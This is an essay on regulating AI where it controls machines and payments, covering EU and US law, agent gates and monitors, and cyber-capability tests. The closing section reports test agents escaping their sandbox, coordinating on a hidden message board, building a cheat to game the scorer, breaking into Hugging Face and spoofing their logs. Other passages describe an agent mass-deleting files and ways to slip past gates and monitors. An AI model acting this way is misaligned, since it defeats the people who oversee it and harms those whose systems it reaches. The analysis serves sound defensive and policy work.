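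The same regulation takes industrial machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's existing rules on machines, to apply by August 2028. A manufacturer of robot arms will therefore find its AI duties in the law that already covers guards and emergency stops. Those duties must still reflect the ones in the AI Act.

### SCHUFA: when a score becomes a decision

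Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions about individuals that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, and a tired clerk approves the recommendation. Because the clerk took part, the word "solely" would seem to exclude the decision from Article 22.

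The Court of Justice of the European Union took a broader view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case began when a lender denied a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, because of a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not get a full explanation from either company, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

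The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the judges relied on a finding by the German court that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". They also wanted to close the gap that had kept OQ from getting meaningful information about the score's logic, which people subject to an automated decision are entitled to. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that having human staff involved made no difference if they almost always followed the score.

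On this reading, the bank clerk's click makes very little difference to whether a decision counts as automated. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the ruling also made Article 22 a prohibition in principle on automated decisions of this kind, so the customer doesn't have to object first. Exceptions exist for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to settle whether a German law provided such an exception.

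The SCHUFA case is awkward for anyone who hopes to regulate the points where software controls a system and leave computation alone. SCHUFA calculates a credit score and sends it to banks, but it has no authority over any loan. The same score can be a decision at one bank and only information at another, depending on how heavily each relies on it. SCHUFA may not know how heavily each bank relies on the score, and either bank could change its practice without telling anyone.

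The court also left "strongly" without a number, and the obvious measure, how often a clerk follows the model's recommendations, is misleading. Suppose the model recommends 300 refusals in a month. A clerk who never opens the files will refuse all 300. If the model is good, a clerk who reads every file carefully might refuse 290, so their records look similar even though only the careful clerk is making decisions. The bank would learn more by slipping in 50 test files with plainly wrong recommendations. The careful clerk might catch 45 of them, and the other would catch none.

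### The doctor who could have checked

Whether US law regulates medical software depends partly on whether a health professional can check its recommendations. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, known as clinical decision support, if it meets four conditions. First, the software must not analyse medical images or signals from devices such as heart monitors. Second, it must work with the kind of medical information that doctors ordinarily use. Third, it must support or make recommendations to a health professional. Fourth, it must let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend anyone to "rely primarily" on it, in the statute's words as quoted in the FDA's *Clinical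 Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA calls software that meets these conditions "non-device" and does not regulate it.

Suppose the adviser now recommends an antibiotic dose for a patient with a routine infection, and a doctor clicks "approve" after three seconds. If the screen showed her the patient's kidney function, the dosing guideline and how the two led to the recommendation, the maker may well qualify for the American exemption, even if she read none of it. The exemption depends on what the maker intended and what the doctor had the chance to see, whereas the judges in the SCHUFA case looked at what lenders actually did. Even if every doctor in the hospital approved every recommendation unread, the maker could still cite what its screen showed to claim the exemption. If a lender's staff did the same with comparable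 financial decisions, a European court applying the SCHUFA reasoning would probably find that the software had made them.

The FDA takes account of the doctor's circumstances by considering how urgent the decision is. It issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and revised it on 29 January, according to *FDA Clinical Decision Support CDS Guide* (Chen, 2026). Under the previous guidance, from 2022, software for urgent decisions failed the third condition, on recommendations. The agency now deals with urgency mainly under the fourth, because someone who has to act at once may have no opportunity to review the basis for a recommendation. It will also consider how automated the software is, as National Law Review reports. This is a clear improvement, because it ties the rule to whether a person could really have checked the recommendation. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical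 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticizes the FDA for still not explaining when a decision counts as time-critical. Responding to a warning that a patient is going into septic shock must be time-critical, but it is harder to say whether signing a prescription before the pharmacy closes is.

The new guidance is, however, more permissive toward software that offers a single recommendation instead of several options, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. A single recommendation is often what a doctor needs, and adding two bad options wouldn't help. But a tired doctor shown one answer above an "approve" button doesn't have to choose between options, as a list would require.

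The word "basis" is also harder to apply to language models. A dosing calculator can show its formula and inputs, and a doctor can redo the sum. A language model can cite a guideline and explain its recommendation, but the explanation is further output from the same model and may not describe how it arrived at the dose. A doctor can usefully check the recommendation against the guideline, but she can't check the model's reasoning as she can the calculator's. Covington notes that the agency's guidance doesn't address AI, so the agency hasn't settled which kind of checking is enough.

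### Nuclear launch

US policy on nuclear weapons has no threshold of this kind. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires "positive human actions". In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

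Applying this rule doesn't require calculating how strongly an officer relied on a machine. The rule is workable because the weapons have one owner, which built physical locks, codes and two-person procedures around them decades ago, and because everybody hopes never to give the command. A water company that required two people with separate keys for each change of dose would have to change the dose much less often, and a bank that handles a million payments a day couldn't use such a procedure for each one at all.

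An absolute rule also guarantees only that a person acts, not that the person thinks. A president who had ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would be in much the same position as the operator at four in the morning, with far more at stake. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. Having a human in the loop helped that night because he knew enough to doubt the machine and felt able to say so. The 2022 promise partly addresses this problem because it covers the actions that inform a president as well as those that carry out the order, so people have to take part in assessing the warning too.

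The rule is only weakly binding, because an administration can change a promise made in a posture review and the statement in the defence act carries no penalty. In 2023, members of Congress proposed a firmer rule that would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

### Whether the answers can agree

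Small changes to the facts show how much the tests differ. If the chlorine adviser's supplier adopts an acceptable-use policy, the plant may no longer have a duty in Montana, but nothing changes in the EU. If the supplier advertises protection against contamination instead of savings on chlorine, the adviser becomes much more likely to count as high-risk in the EU. If the maker of the medical version adds a panel that shows the guideline, the maker may no longer need the FDA's permission. Only the bank example involves a change in who is deciding. If the bank's clerks start overturning a quarter of the recommendations they receive, a credit score may no longer count as a decision.

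Some of this disagreement is reasonable. The AI Act and the FDA's rules have to classify a product before anyone buys it, when there is no record of how people use it, so they rely on its purpose and design. OQ had already lost her loan when the court heard her case, and it could consider what lenders had been doing for years. A single definition of control would work badly either for classifying products in advance or for judging a case afterwards. Under both the European rules and the American medical one, a person's presence isn't enough to show that the person is in control. Montana's phrase "substantial factor" suggests the same, but the law's exclusions cancel its effect.

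A legislature that wanted a workable test for when software controls machines or payments could reasonably start from Ohio's word "capable". If software can operate a machine or make a payment without a person, the law could treat it as being in control, even if its owner has promised to seek approval. An inspector can establish this in an afternoon by checking passwords and permissions. Software that can't act without approval needs a second test of whether the people who approve its recommendations catch the bad ones. The only good evidence for that comes from trials with deliberate mistakes, and the results would go out of date, because an operator who catches nine mistakes out of ten in her first month may catch far fewer after a year in which the model has hardly ever been wrong.

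A gate on the chlorine pump doesn't need either test. The range check failed to stop the dose of 3.6, but a controller that allowed increases of only 0.2 every ten minutes would have spread the rise over most of an hour, whether a person or the software was in control. That might have been long enough for a second sensor to reveal the problem. A limit like this wouldn't catch a wrongful loan refusal or a bad prescription within the normal range, so laws covering banks and hospitals still need a test of how much of the decision the software made.

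## Agents that act through general-purpose tools

A chlorine pump does one thing, so its owner can guard it with one limit. An agent with a web browser can order chemicals, move money or cancel someone's insurance, and its user may have allowed all of this by ticking a single box. Such an agent can do damage using only the access a person gave it.

### How text becomes an action

A language model produces text, and a tool call is text in an agreed format. The developer gives the model a list of tools, describing what each does and the inputs it needs. When the model outputs a request such as "search flights, London to Oslo, 9 March", ordinary software recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model processes next. The model then produces another request or a final answer. *VIGIL* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents, calls the full sequence of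 these calls an "execution". Every request passes through the software between the model and its tools, so that software is an obvious place for a gate.

How much that gate can check depends on the tool. A flight search has a few inputs with clear meanings. A browser has inputs such as "open this address" and "click here", whose effects depend on the website. A click that plays a video and one that sends 4,800 dollars may both reach the gate as a pair of screen coordinates. A command line, where users type instructions to the computer, is more general still. Its only input is a line of text, but an agent can use it to run any program on the machine that its account permits, including one it has just written.

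A logged-in account can carry authority that its owner has forgotten about. Someone who lets an agent tidy her inbox may also be letting it reset her password at every service that sends reset links to that address. If 60 services do so and each offers 50 operations, that one permission gives the agent access to 3,000 operations.

Some of the systems an agent can reach through general-purpose tools still have their own safeguards, such as a bank's cap on payments. The tools mainly weaken safeguards placed near the agent, and they let it reach systems that nobody thought to protect.

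### Two harmless permissions

Suppose an online shop lets an agent read its customer database to answer questions about orders, and open web pages to track parcels. The agent can then leak customer data without exceeding its permissions, although neither permission seems to allow this. Opening a web page sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, so if the agent puts a customer's name and phone number in the address, the site's owner receives them. The agent might do this by mistake, or because a web page it had read contained hidden instructions.

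McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, gives a similar example in which the agent can also send email. The company filters outgoing emails for sensitive data, but the data leaves through the browser, which the filter doesn't cover. The filter also looks for credit card numbers, although the agent has no access to any. McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, uses the example to compare what a system can do with what its controls cover. He considers anything the system can do outside those controls a risk, and calls controls on things it can't do "theater".

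The leak is a failure of complete mediation, and an inspector who approves permissions one at a time is unlikely to find it. Using each tool at most once, an agent with 20 tools can form 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples, and a twenty-first tool adds 40 pairs. Nearly all of these sequences are harmless, but someone has to find the ones that aren't.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

The shop might try to inspect each program the agent writes and reject any that would leak data. McCann argues that no inspection can do this reliably for all programs, because of a theorem the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that behaviour.

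No algorithm can perfectly check whether programs leak data. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P with its network connection cut off and then, if P finishes, emails the customer database to a stranger. The new program leaks data only if P finishes, so a perfect leak checker could determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

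The theorem doesn't rule out imperfect checkers. A checker that rejects every program it can't prove safe will never let a leak through, though it will also reject harmless programs. McCann acknowledges that the shop could also restrict the agent to a simple language in which software can always work out what a program will do. The theorem isn't an argument against testing models before release either, since a regulator who runs tests is looking for evidence of danger and doesn't need a proof covering every possible program.

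McCann's own solution is to separate computing from acting. Programs can perform any calculation, but their language has no instruction for sending, deleting or paying. To act, a program has to produce a structured request that specifies the action, its inputs and the requester. One gate receives every request and either carries it out or refuses it. The gate only has to check whether each request has the necessary permission, which is always decidable, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

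This is Anderson's reference monitor applied to everything an agent does. McCann says the separation is old, since databases and operating systems already use it. He adds 454 computer-checked theorems proving that every action in such a system passes through the gate and that its programs can still compute anything an ordinary program can. In his measurements, a typical run took 0.23 milliseconds with the gate's checks and 0.24 without, so any delay was too small to detect.

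A system built this way has complete mediation by design, which would close the gap between the shop's email filter and its browser. But McCann says most existing agent software would need rebuilding, because it mixes calculation with action and nobody can separate the two afterwards. A law requiring this design would therefore regulate how companies build agents, which goes well beyond limiting pumps and payments.

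McCann also argues that partial coverage is inadequate for agents because they take so many actions. If a monitor covers 99 per cent of the possible routes, the chance that at least one of n actions escapes it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

or 63 per cent after 100 actions. This treats each action as an independent draw from all the routes. An agent that tracks 100 parcels on the same website uses the same route every time, so if the monitor covers that route, none of the 100 escapes. An agent that an attacker has steered towards the gap will escape on the first try. The figure is too gloomy for routine work and too optimistic when someone is looking for the gap.

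### A gate with a memory

McCann writes that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy. A gate can avoid this problem by waiting until the program requests the action. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that observes a program's steps and stops the program just before a forbidden one can enforce only rules whose violations show up at a definite point in the sequence of steps. Limits on observable events are rules of this kind.

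One of his examples, a rule that a program may not send anything after it has read a file, almost fits the shop. The monitor needs two states. In the first, the program may do anything. Once the program reads a file, the monitor moves permanently to the second state and blocks every attempt to send. The shop's gate could likewise block the agent from opening web pages once it has read the customer database.

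Such a gate has to keep a record of what the agent did earlier. As *VIGIL* points out, rules applied to each request separately can't express conditions about order or history. McCann's permission check would not stop the leak by itself, because the shop had granted permission both to read the database and to open web pages. Someone would still have to write a rule that connects the two actions.

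The rule would also stop the agent from looking up an order and then tracking the parcel, which is what the shop wanted it for. A more practical gate would allow only pages on the courier's website whose addresses consist of a fixed beginning and a valid parcel number. This would in effect replace the browser with a parcel-tracking tool.

Schneider also showed that no monitor of this kind can exactly enforce the rule the shop wants, which is that no information about customers leaks. Whether information has leaked depends partly on what the program would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the agent opens a page about Oslo if a customer has paid her debts and a page about Bergen if she hasn't. Neither visit looks suspicious, but anyone who knows the pattern and sees which page the agent opened learns whether she has paid. The gate can prevent this only with a stricter rule, such as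 a ban on web access after reading the database, and the stricter rule also blocks harmless work.

Refusals also can't make something happen. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else first, but it can't make the seller deliver. A gate on the chlorine pump has the same limitation. It can block an overdose, but if the controller requests no chlorine, a backup controller is needed to add any.

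Schneider's result depends on the program being unable to interfere with the monitor (the independence condition) and on the rule covering every way of sending a message. He warned that some of these ways may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider corrected part of his theory by showing that monitors can't enforce every rule he had thought possible. They also explained that a monitor may fail because it lacks the computing power to work out what is happening. A more powerful monitor might then succeed, but if the relevant events can't be observed from that position, no monitor placed there will work. A gate that receives only the coordinates of a click can't see the payee or the amount, so the check belongs at the bank, where both are visible.

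### Exact limits and fallible judges

Software can enforce some rules exactly and others only approximately. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) compares three rules for an assistant that sends emails and payments. The first caps how much it can pay each recipient in a day. The second forbids it to send anything after the user withdraws its access. The third forbids it to email personal data to anyone not on an approved list.

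For the cap c, the gate keeps a running total s for each recipient and allows a new payment v only if

s + v ≤ c

The gate can perfectly enforce a cap of 5,000 dollars for each recipient, and it can also enforce the withdrawal of access. But even an exact rule needs careful drafting. This cap doesn't limit total spending, since an agent that pays 100 recipients can spend 500,000 dollars. The gate also needs to keep a running total for the whole account.

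Enforcing the rule on personal data requires a checker, usually another model, that can judge what a message means, and the checker will make mistakes. Suppose an office sends 10,000 emails a day, of which 10 break the rule. If the checker misses 10 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless emails, it will stop 9 of the 10 violations and about 200 harmless emails. A stricter setting would stop more violations but also more harmless emails.

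Ray adds that blocking an action can change what the agent tries next. An agent that can't email a file may put it on a shared drive instead, so recordings of agents working without a gate may not show how well the gate will perform. An attacker can also reword a message to get it past the judge.

Developers have made progress even with the command line, where a single tool can do almost anything. *Tether* (2026) monitors the low-level requests that programs make to the operating system, infers actions from them, and applies rules that account for earlier actions. On two sets of coding tasks, it caught every violation and wrongly flagged 2.3 to 5 per cent of harmless runs. At those rates, a company with 1,000 harmless runs a day would have 23 to 50 false alarms a day, which a small team could handle. These results cover only runs whose actions *Tether* can model, so they give no assurance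 about other actions.

### Damage within the rules

McCann concedes that a perfect gate with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy". *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) likewise separates the proof that software obeys a rule from the evidence that obeying it keeps people safe. The shop can't learn from the computer-checked theorems that its agent shouldn't have had both permissions.

Permission to delete files can be broader than it looks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The cause is given in SC Media UK's headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another. A program allowed to delete the contents of one folder can therefore delete files in a different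 one, and a gate that checks only the first folder's name may not stop it.

The agent deleted about 466 files a second, too fast for anyone watching the screen to save much. A limit of 100 files a minute would have kept the loss to about 170 in the same time. But programmers often delete folders that contain tens of thousands of temporary files, and many would switch such a limit off. A better safeguard would be to keep deleted files for a week in a store that the agent can't empty. The agent could still work at full speed, and its owner could undo the mistake. Emails and cryptocurrency payments are harder to protect this way, because the sender usually can't get them back.

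### The legal objection

The European Union wrote its AI Act before AI agents were in wide use, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that it is poorly suited to them. They begin with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. A later version did better at Anthropic, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A minimum price and a list of permitted products would have prevented much of this without any improvement in the model.

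They mainly criticise the act for attaching duties to fixed artefacts. It classifies AI systems largely by their intended use, and identifies the riskiest general-purpose models mainly by their capabilities, using computing power as a proxy. An agent's risk also depends on its tools and permissions, which can change after the sale. A calendar assistant can start moving money once its user connects it to her bank account, even though the model hasn't changed. The bank's payment cap applies from the first transaction, which is a good argument for gates. However, a statutory list of levers also goes out of date.

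Gardhouse and her co-authors also describe a problem of "many hands". One company may train the model, another build the agent, a third supply the browser tool and a fourth deploy the agent. Toolmakers often fall outside the act's main categories, so the act relies largely on contracts to make them share information. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them with human oversight measures, but doesn't clearly require deployers to carry out those measures.

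Making each lever's owner responsible for its gate makes it simpler to assign responsibility when the lever is a bank account, because the bank is responsible no matter who built the agent. It doesn't work for the shop's data leak. The database correctly accepted an authorised query, and the website received a request as it normally would. Only the shop, or the company that runs its agent software, could see that the query led to the request. A rule against dangerous combinations therefore has to apply to deployers and the companies that build agents, even if the rest of the law applies only to owners of levers.

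Regulators also know too little about what agents do once they are in use, because the act relies largely on reports companies make before a product goes on sale. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 to cover all its work on AI. METR, a private organisation that focuses on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models, employs 30 people. Gates could supply some of the missing information by recording each request they allow or refuse, but regulators would need staff to examine the records.

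Gardhouse and colleagues recommend looking at the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what agents do, and at existing contract, tort and financial law. This comes close to regulation at actuation points, but they don't suggest abandoning rules on models. Some protections, such as stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, are more reliable if the developer builds them in once than if every company using the model must add its own.

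### Narrower keys and signed limits

One way to limit agents with general-purpose tools is to narrow each permission. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mentions two such proposals: identifiers for agents and authenticated delegation, which lets a service verify that a user has given an agent certain powers.

An identifier shows a bank or website which agent is making a request, and perhaps who is responsible for it. If one supplier's agents start sending duplicate payments, the bank can block them without blocking its other customers. But an identifier alone doesn't limit what an agent is authorized to do, and an agent working through a person's logged-in browser may look like that person. Identifiers are therefore most useful with deployers who want to cooperate.

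A user can reduce an agent's authority by giving it a delegated credential instead of her password. This is a separate digital key that allows only certain operations until a certain date. The key for an email assistant might let it label and archive messages from a few senders but not read password-reset links, so it could no longer use her inbox to get into 60 other services. This works only if the email company offers such keys, which a legislature could require of large providers. The agent must also be unable to issue itself a broader key, so it can't have a browser that is logged in to the user's full account.

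A signed mandate can limit payments still more precisely. The firm's accountant writes a mandate allowing the agent to pay three named suppliers up to 5,000 dollars at a time and 25,000 in total before the end of the month. She signs it with a secret digital key that the agent can't reach. When the agent requests a payment, the bank uses the matching public key to confirm that she signed the mandate and that nobody has altered it. The bank then checks the payee, amount, date and running total against the mandate.

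Under the bank limits described earlier, a faulty agent could have lost 700,000 dollars in a week. With the mandate, it can lose 25,000 in a month, and only to the three suppliers. A false invoice in a real supplier's name could still succeed if the money went to that supplier's usual account. The running total also has to be kept in one place, because if two payment companies accept the same mandate and don't share their totals, the agent can spend 50,000.

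Someone also has to decide who sets the cap. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched Agent OS, which lets agents trade on users' accounts. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), Agent OS has no built-in loss limits and leaves users to set limits on subaccounts. Under the stricter American rule for stockbrokers, the broker has to set a limit that the customer can't change. For consumers, a legislature could require a low default limit that stays in place unless the user deliberately raises it.

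### Confirmation screens

Regulators could also require agents to ask before they act. Feng and colleagues examined 22 agent systems and found six features of their interfaces that regulators might make compulsory:

- The user can see the agent's reasoning, plans and actions.
- The user can interrupt the agent or take over from it.
- The agent requires supervision when it handles sensitive information, and collects less of it.
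- The user can set rules for the agent, including which actions need approval.
- The user can inspect and edit what the agent has stored in its memory.
- The user can see whether the agent is working in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and whether the sandbox is still secure.

Laws already regulate interfaces in other fields, such as by requiring an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Feng and colleagues would start with the features that companies have the least reason to provide voluntarily, such as information about the state of the sandbox. They treat approval as customisable by users, so a law requiring everyone to confirm certain actions would go further than they do.

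Such a law would have to require approval for only a few actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and the user spends five seconds on each, she will spend 83 minutes approving them, and will probably stop reading long before the end. Feng and colleagues also warn that an agent might nudge users towards approval. A confirmation screen makes more sense for rare actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying someone new or permanently deleting a database.

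The screen where a person approves an action should also come from the owner of the system that carries it out. If the agent's own software displays the screen, a fault or an attacker could make it show the wrong payment amount, and an agent with command-line access might be able to bypass it. If the bank's app displays the payee and amount on the customer's phone, an agent on her office computer can't change them. She loses that protection if she lets the agent control her phone too.

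### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the company traced the operation back to June and found that the attackers had compromised engineers' computers, partly through a fake job interview. On 20 October, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools as a step towards reaching two more engineers' computers.

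Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that the new element was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. In his view, the other steps, which included reusing login credentials and exploiting an overly broad permission to deploy software, did not need a model. His account supports limiting what a company's own AI tools can reach, since the attackers could use an existing tool without bringing a model of their own.

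A cap on withdrawals could have reduced the loss however the attackers got in. With a cap of 50 million dollars an hour, they would have needed more than five days to remove 6.3 billion. But anyone who can install new software on an exchange's live systems may also be able to raise or remove the cap. The cap would therefore have to run on a separate system that no engineer could change alone, and the company's AI tools should have no access to it.

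Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers. Segal advises engineers to run unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. He also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward.

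## Capable models that gain access nobody granted

To regulate AI at actuation points, officials list the dangerous ones, and the owner of each guards it and decides which software may send it commands. This approach assumes that a model can reach only the actuation points its deployer has connected it to, or at least that every one it can reach has working access controls. An inspector can use passwords, contracts and wiring to establish which ones the deployer has connected. But what the model can reach also depends on how good it is at breaking into computers, which nobody can determine by inspecting a facility such as a water plant.

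Suppose a water company uses a model only to answer customers' letters. The model has no connection to the chlorine pump, so the pump is not in G. If the model can get from the office network into the plant's network, the pump is in R. The danger then depends on where the dose limit is enforced. If a separate device enforces it, the model still cannot raise the dose above 4 milligrams per litre, because the gate applies the same limit to every command. If the limit is a few lines of code in the PLC and the model has obtained an engineer's access, it can raise the limit and then request a higher dose. The model may also find a lever with no gate, such as a drain valve that the company left unguarded because only its own staff could operate it.

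The objection is therefore weaker than it first appears against a gate that meets all three conditions, but capable models make one of those conditions, independence, much harder to establish. A gate that was independent of the best model of 2024 may not be independent of the best model of 2026, even if the equipment hasn't changed. A regulator has to know what models can do to judge whether a gate is adequate, and the strong form of the proposal was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

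### What the British tests measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability by having models attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

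In April, an AI model could not finish Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system described in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The model got stuck on the ordinary computers that came before the industrial equipment, so its failure was not evidence that such equipment is hard for models to attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The later version had the same name, so a plant owner relying on the April result would have seen no new product name to suggest that the result was out of date.

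Both of those networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the IT network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in earlier ranges, did not deliberately include a way in. Two OpenAI models solved the range the first time the institute used it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

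| Range | Model | Completed | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (corporate) | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | – |
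| Zero Energy (hardened corporate) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed twelve times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. But the difference between 78 and 100 per cent hardly matters to a defender when another attempt costs $168.

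The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The results therefore better describe what a developer's staff can do during testing, or what a thief could do with a stolen copy, than what a paying customer can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users.

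Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice an attack and respond. The effect of defenders can be large. Take a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, as on Cooling Tower, and suppose the attempts are independent. With nobody watching, the attacker can keep trying, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. Now suppose a security team notices half of the failed attempts and shuts the attacker out for good the first time it does. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds falls to

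0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46 per cent

This is less reassuring for GPT-6.2 Astra, which made no failed attempts that a security team could notice. The team would have to catch it during a run. A run of the median length, 15.4 hours, that began at 6 p.m. would end at about 9:24 the next morning, so security staff who work office hours might arrive only shortly before it finished.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they started much like an intruder who was already inside the network but had no login credentials. The test is therefore weaker evidence about breaking in from outside, but quite good evidence about an agent that a company has installed on one of its own office computers, since that agent starts inside too. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately. The error is also a reason for caution about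 gates, because specialists spent months hardening this network and still left part of it open by accident.

The range had no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access. Thesis9 points out that a smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search. Zero Energy simulates an IT network, so it provides little evidence about pumps or valves. The institute's evidence on industrial controls comes from the undefended Cooling Tower. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 39 per cent of the challenges graded "Hard", up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any graded "Elite".

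Even so, an owner can no longer assume that a model will stay in the system where someone put it. The institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it tested exceeded that trend. If an inspector approves a gate for five years, the gate would have to withstand models the inspector knows nothing about.

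### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, during a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The test used a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The researchers had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity and confined each agent to a sandbox without internet access, but the agents got out and reached the internet. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) call it the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems that the public could not yet use.

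The most detailed outside account comes from METR, which sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. Their August report concentrates on 7 to 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, whereas early accounts supposed that they wanted the answers to the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

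The agents also tried to tamper with logs, and 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, meaning they did not truthfully record what the agent had done. Regulators can use records kept at gates to see what agents do only if the gate writes the records itself and stores them where the agent can't reach them.

METR did the work unpaid, and its conclusions depend on what OpenAI let it see. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reproduced by beSpacific, the investigators say that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they point out in the text. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected to the restrictive terms of access and wanted something closer to an air-crash inquiry. That kind of inquiry seems right for an accident of this size, though a six-day visit still produced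 far more information than the public would otherwise have had.

A use-based rule would have been hard to apply to the incident because the developer was still testing its own product. A rule about levers would also have been hard to apply. The sandbox was a gate, since it was supposed to separate the agents from the internet, and it failed. But a statute that listed pumps, aircraft and payment systems would not have included a test laboratory's network connection.

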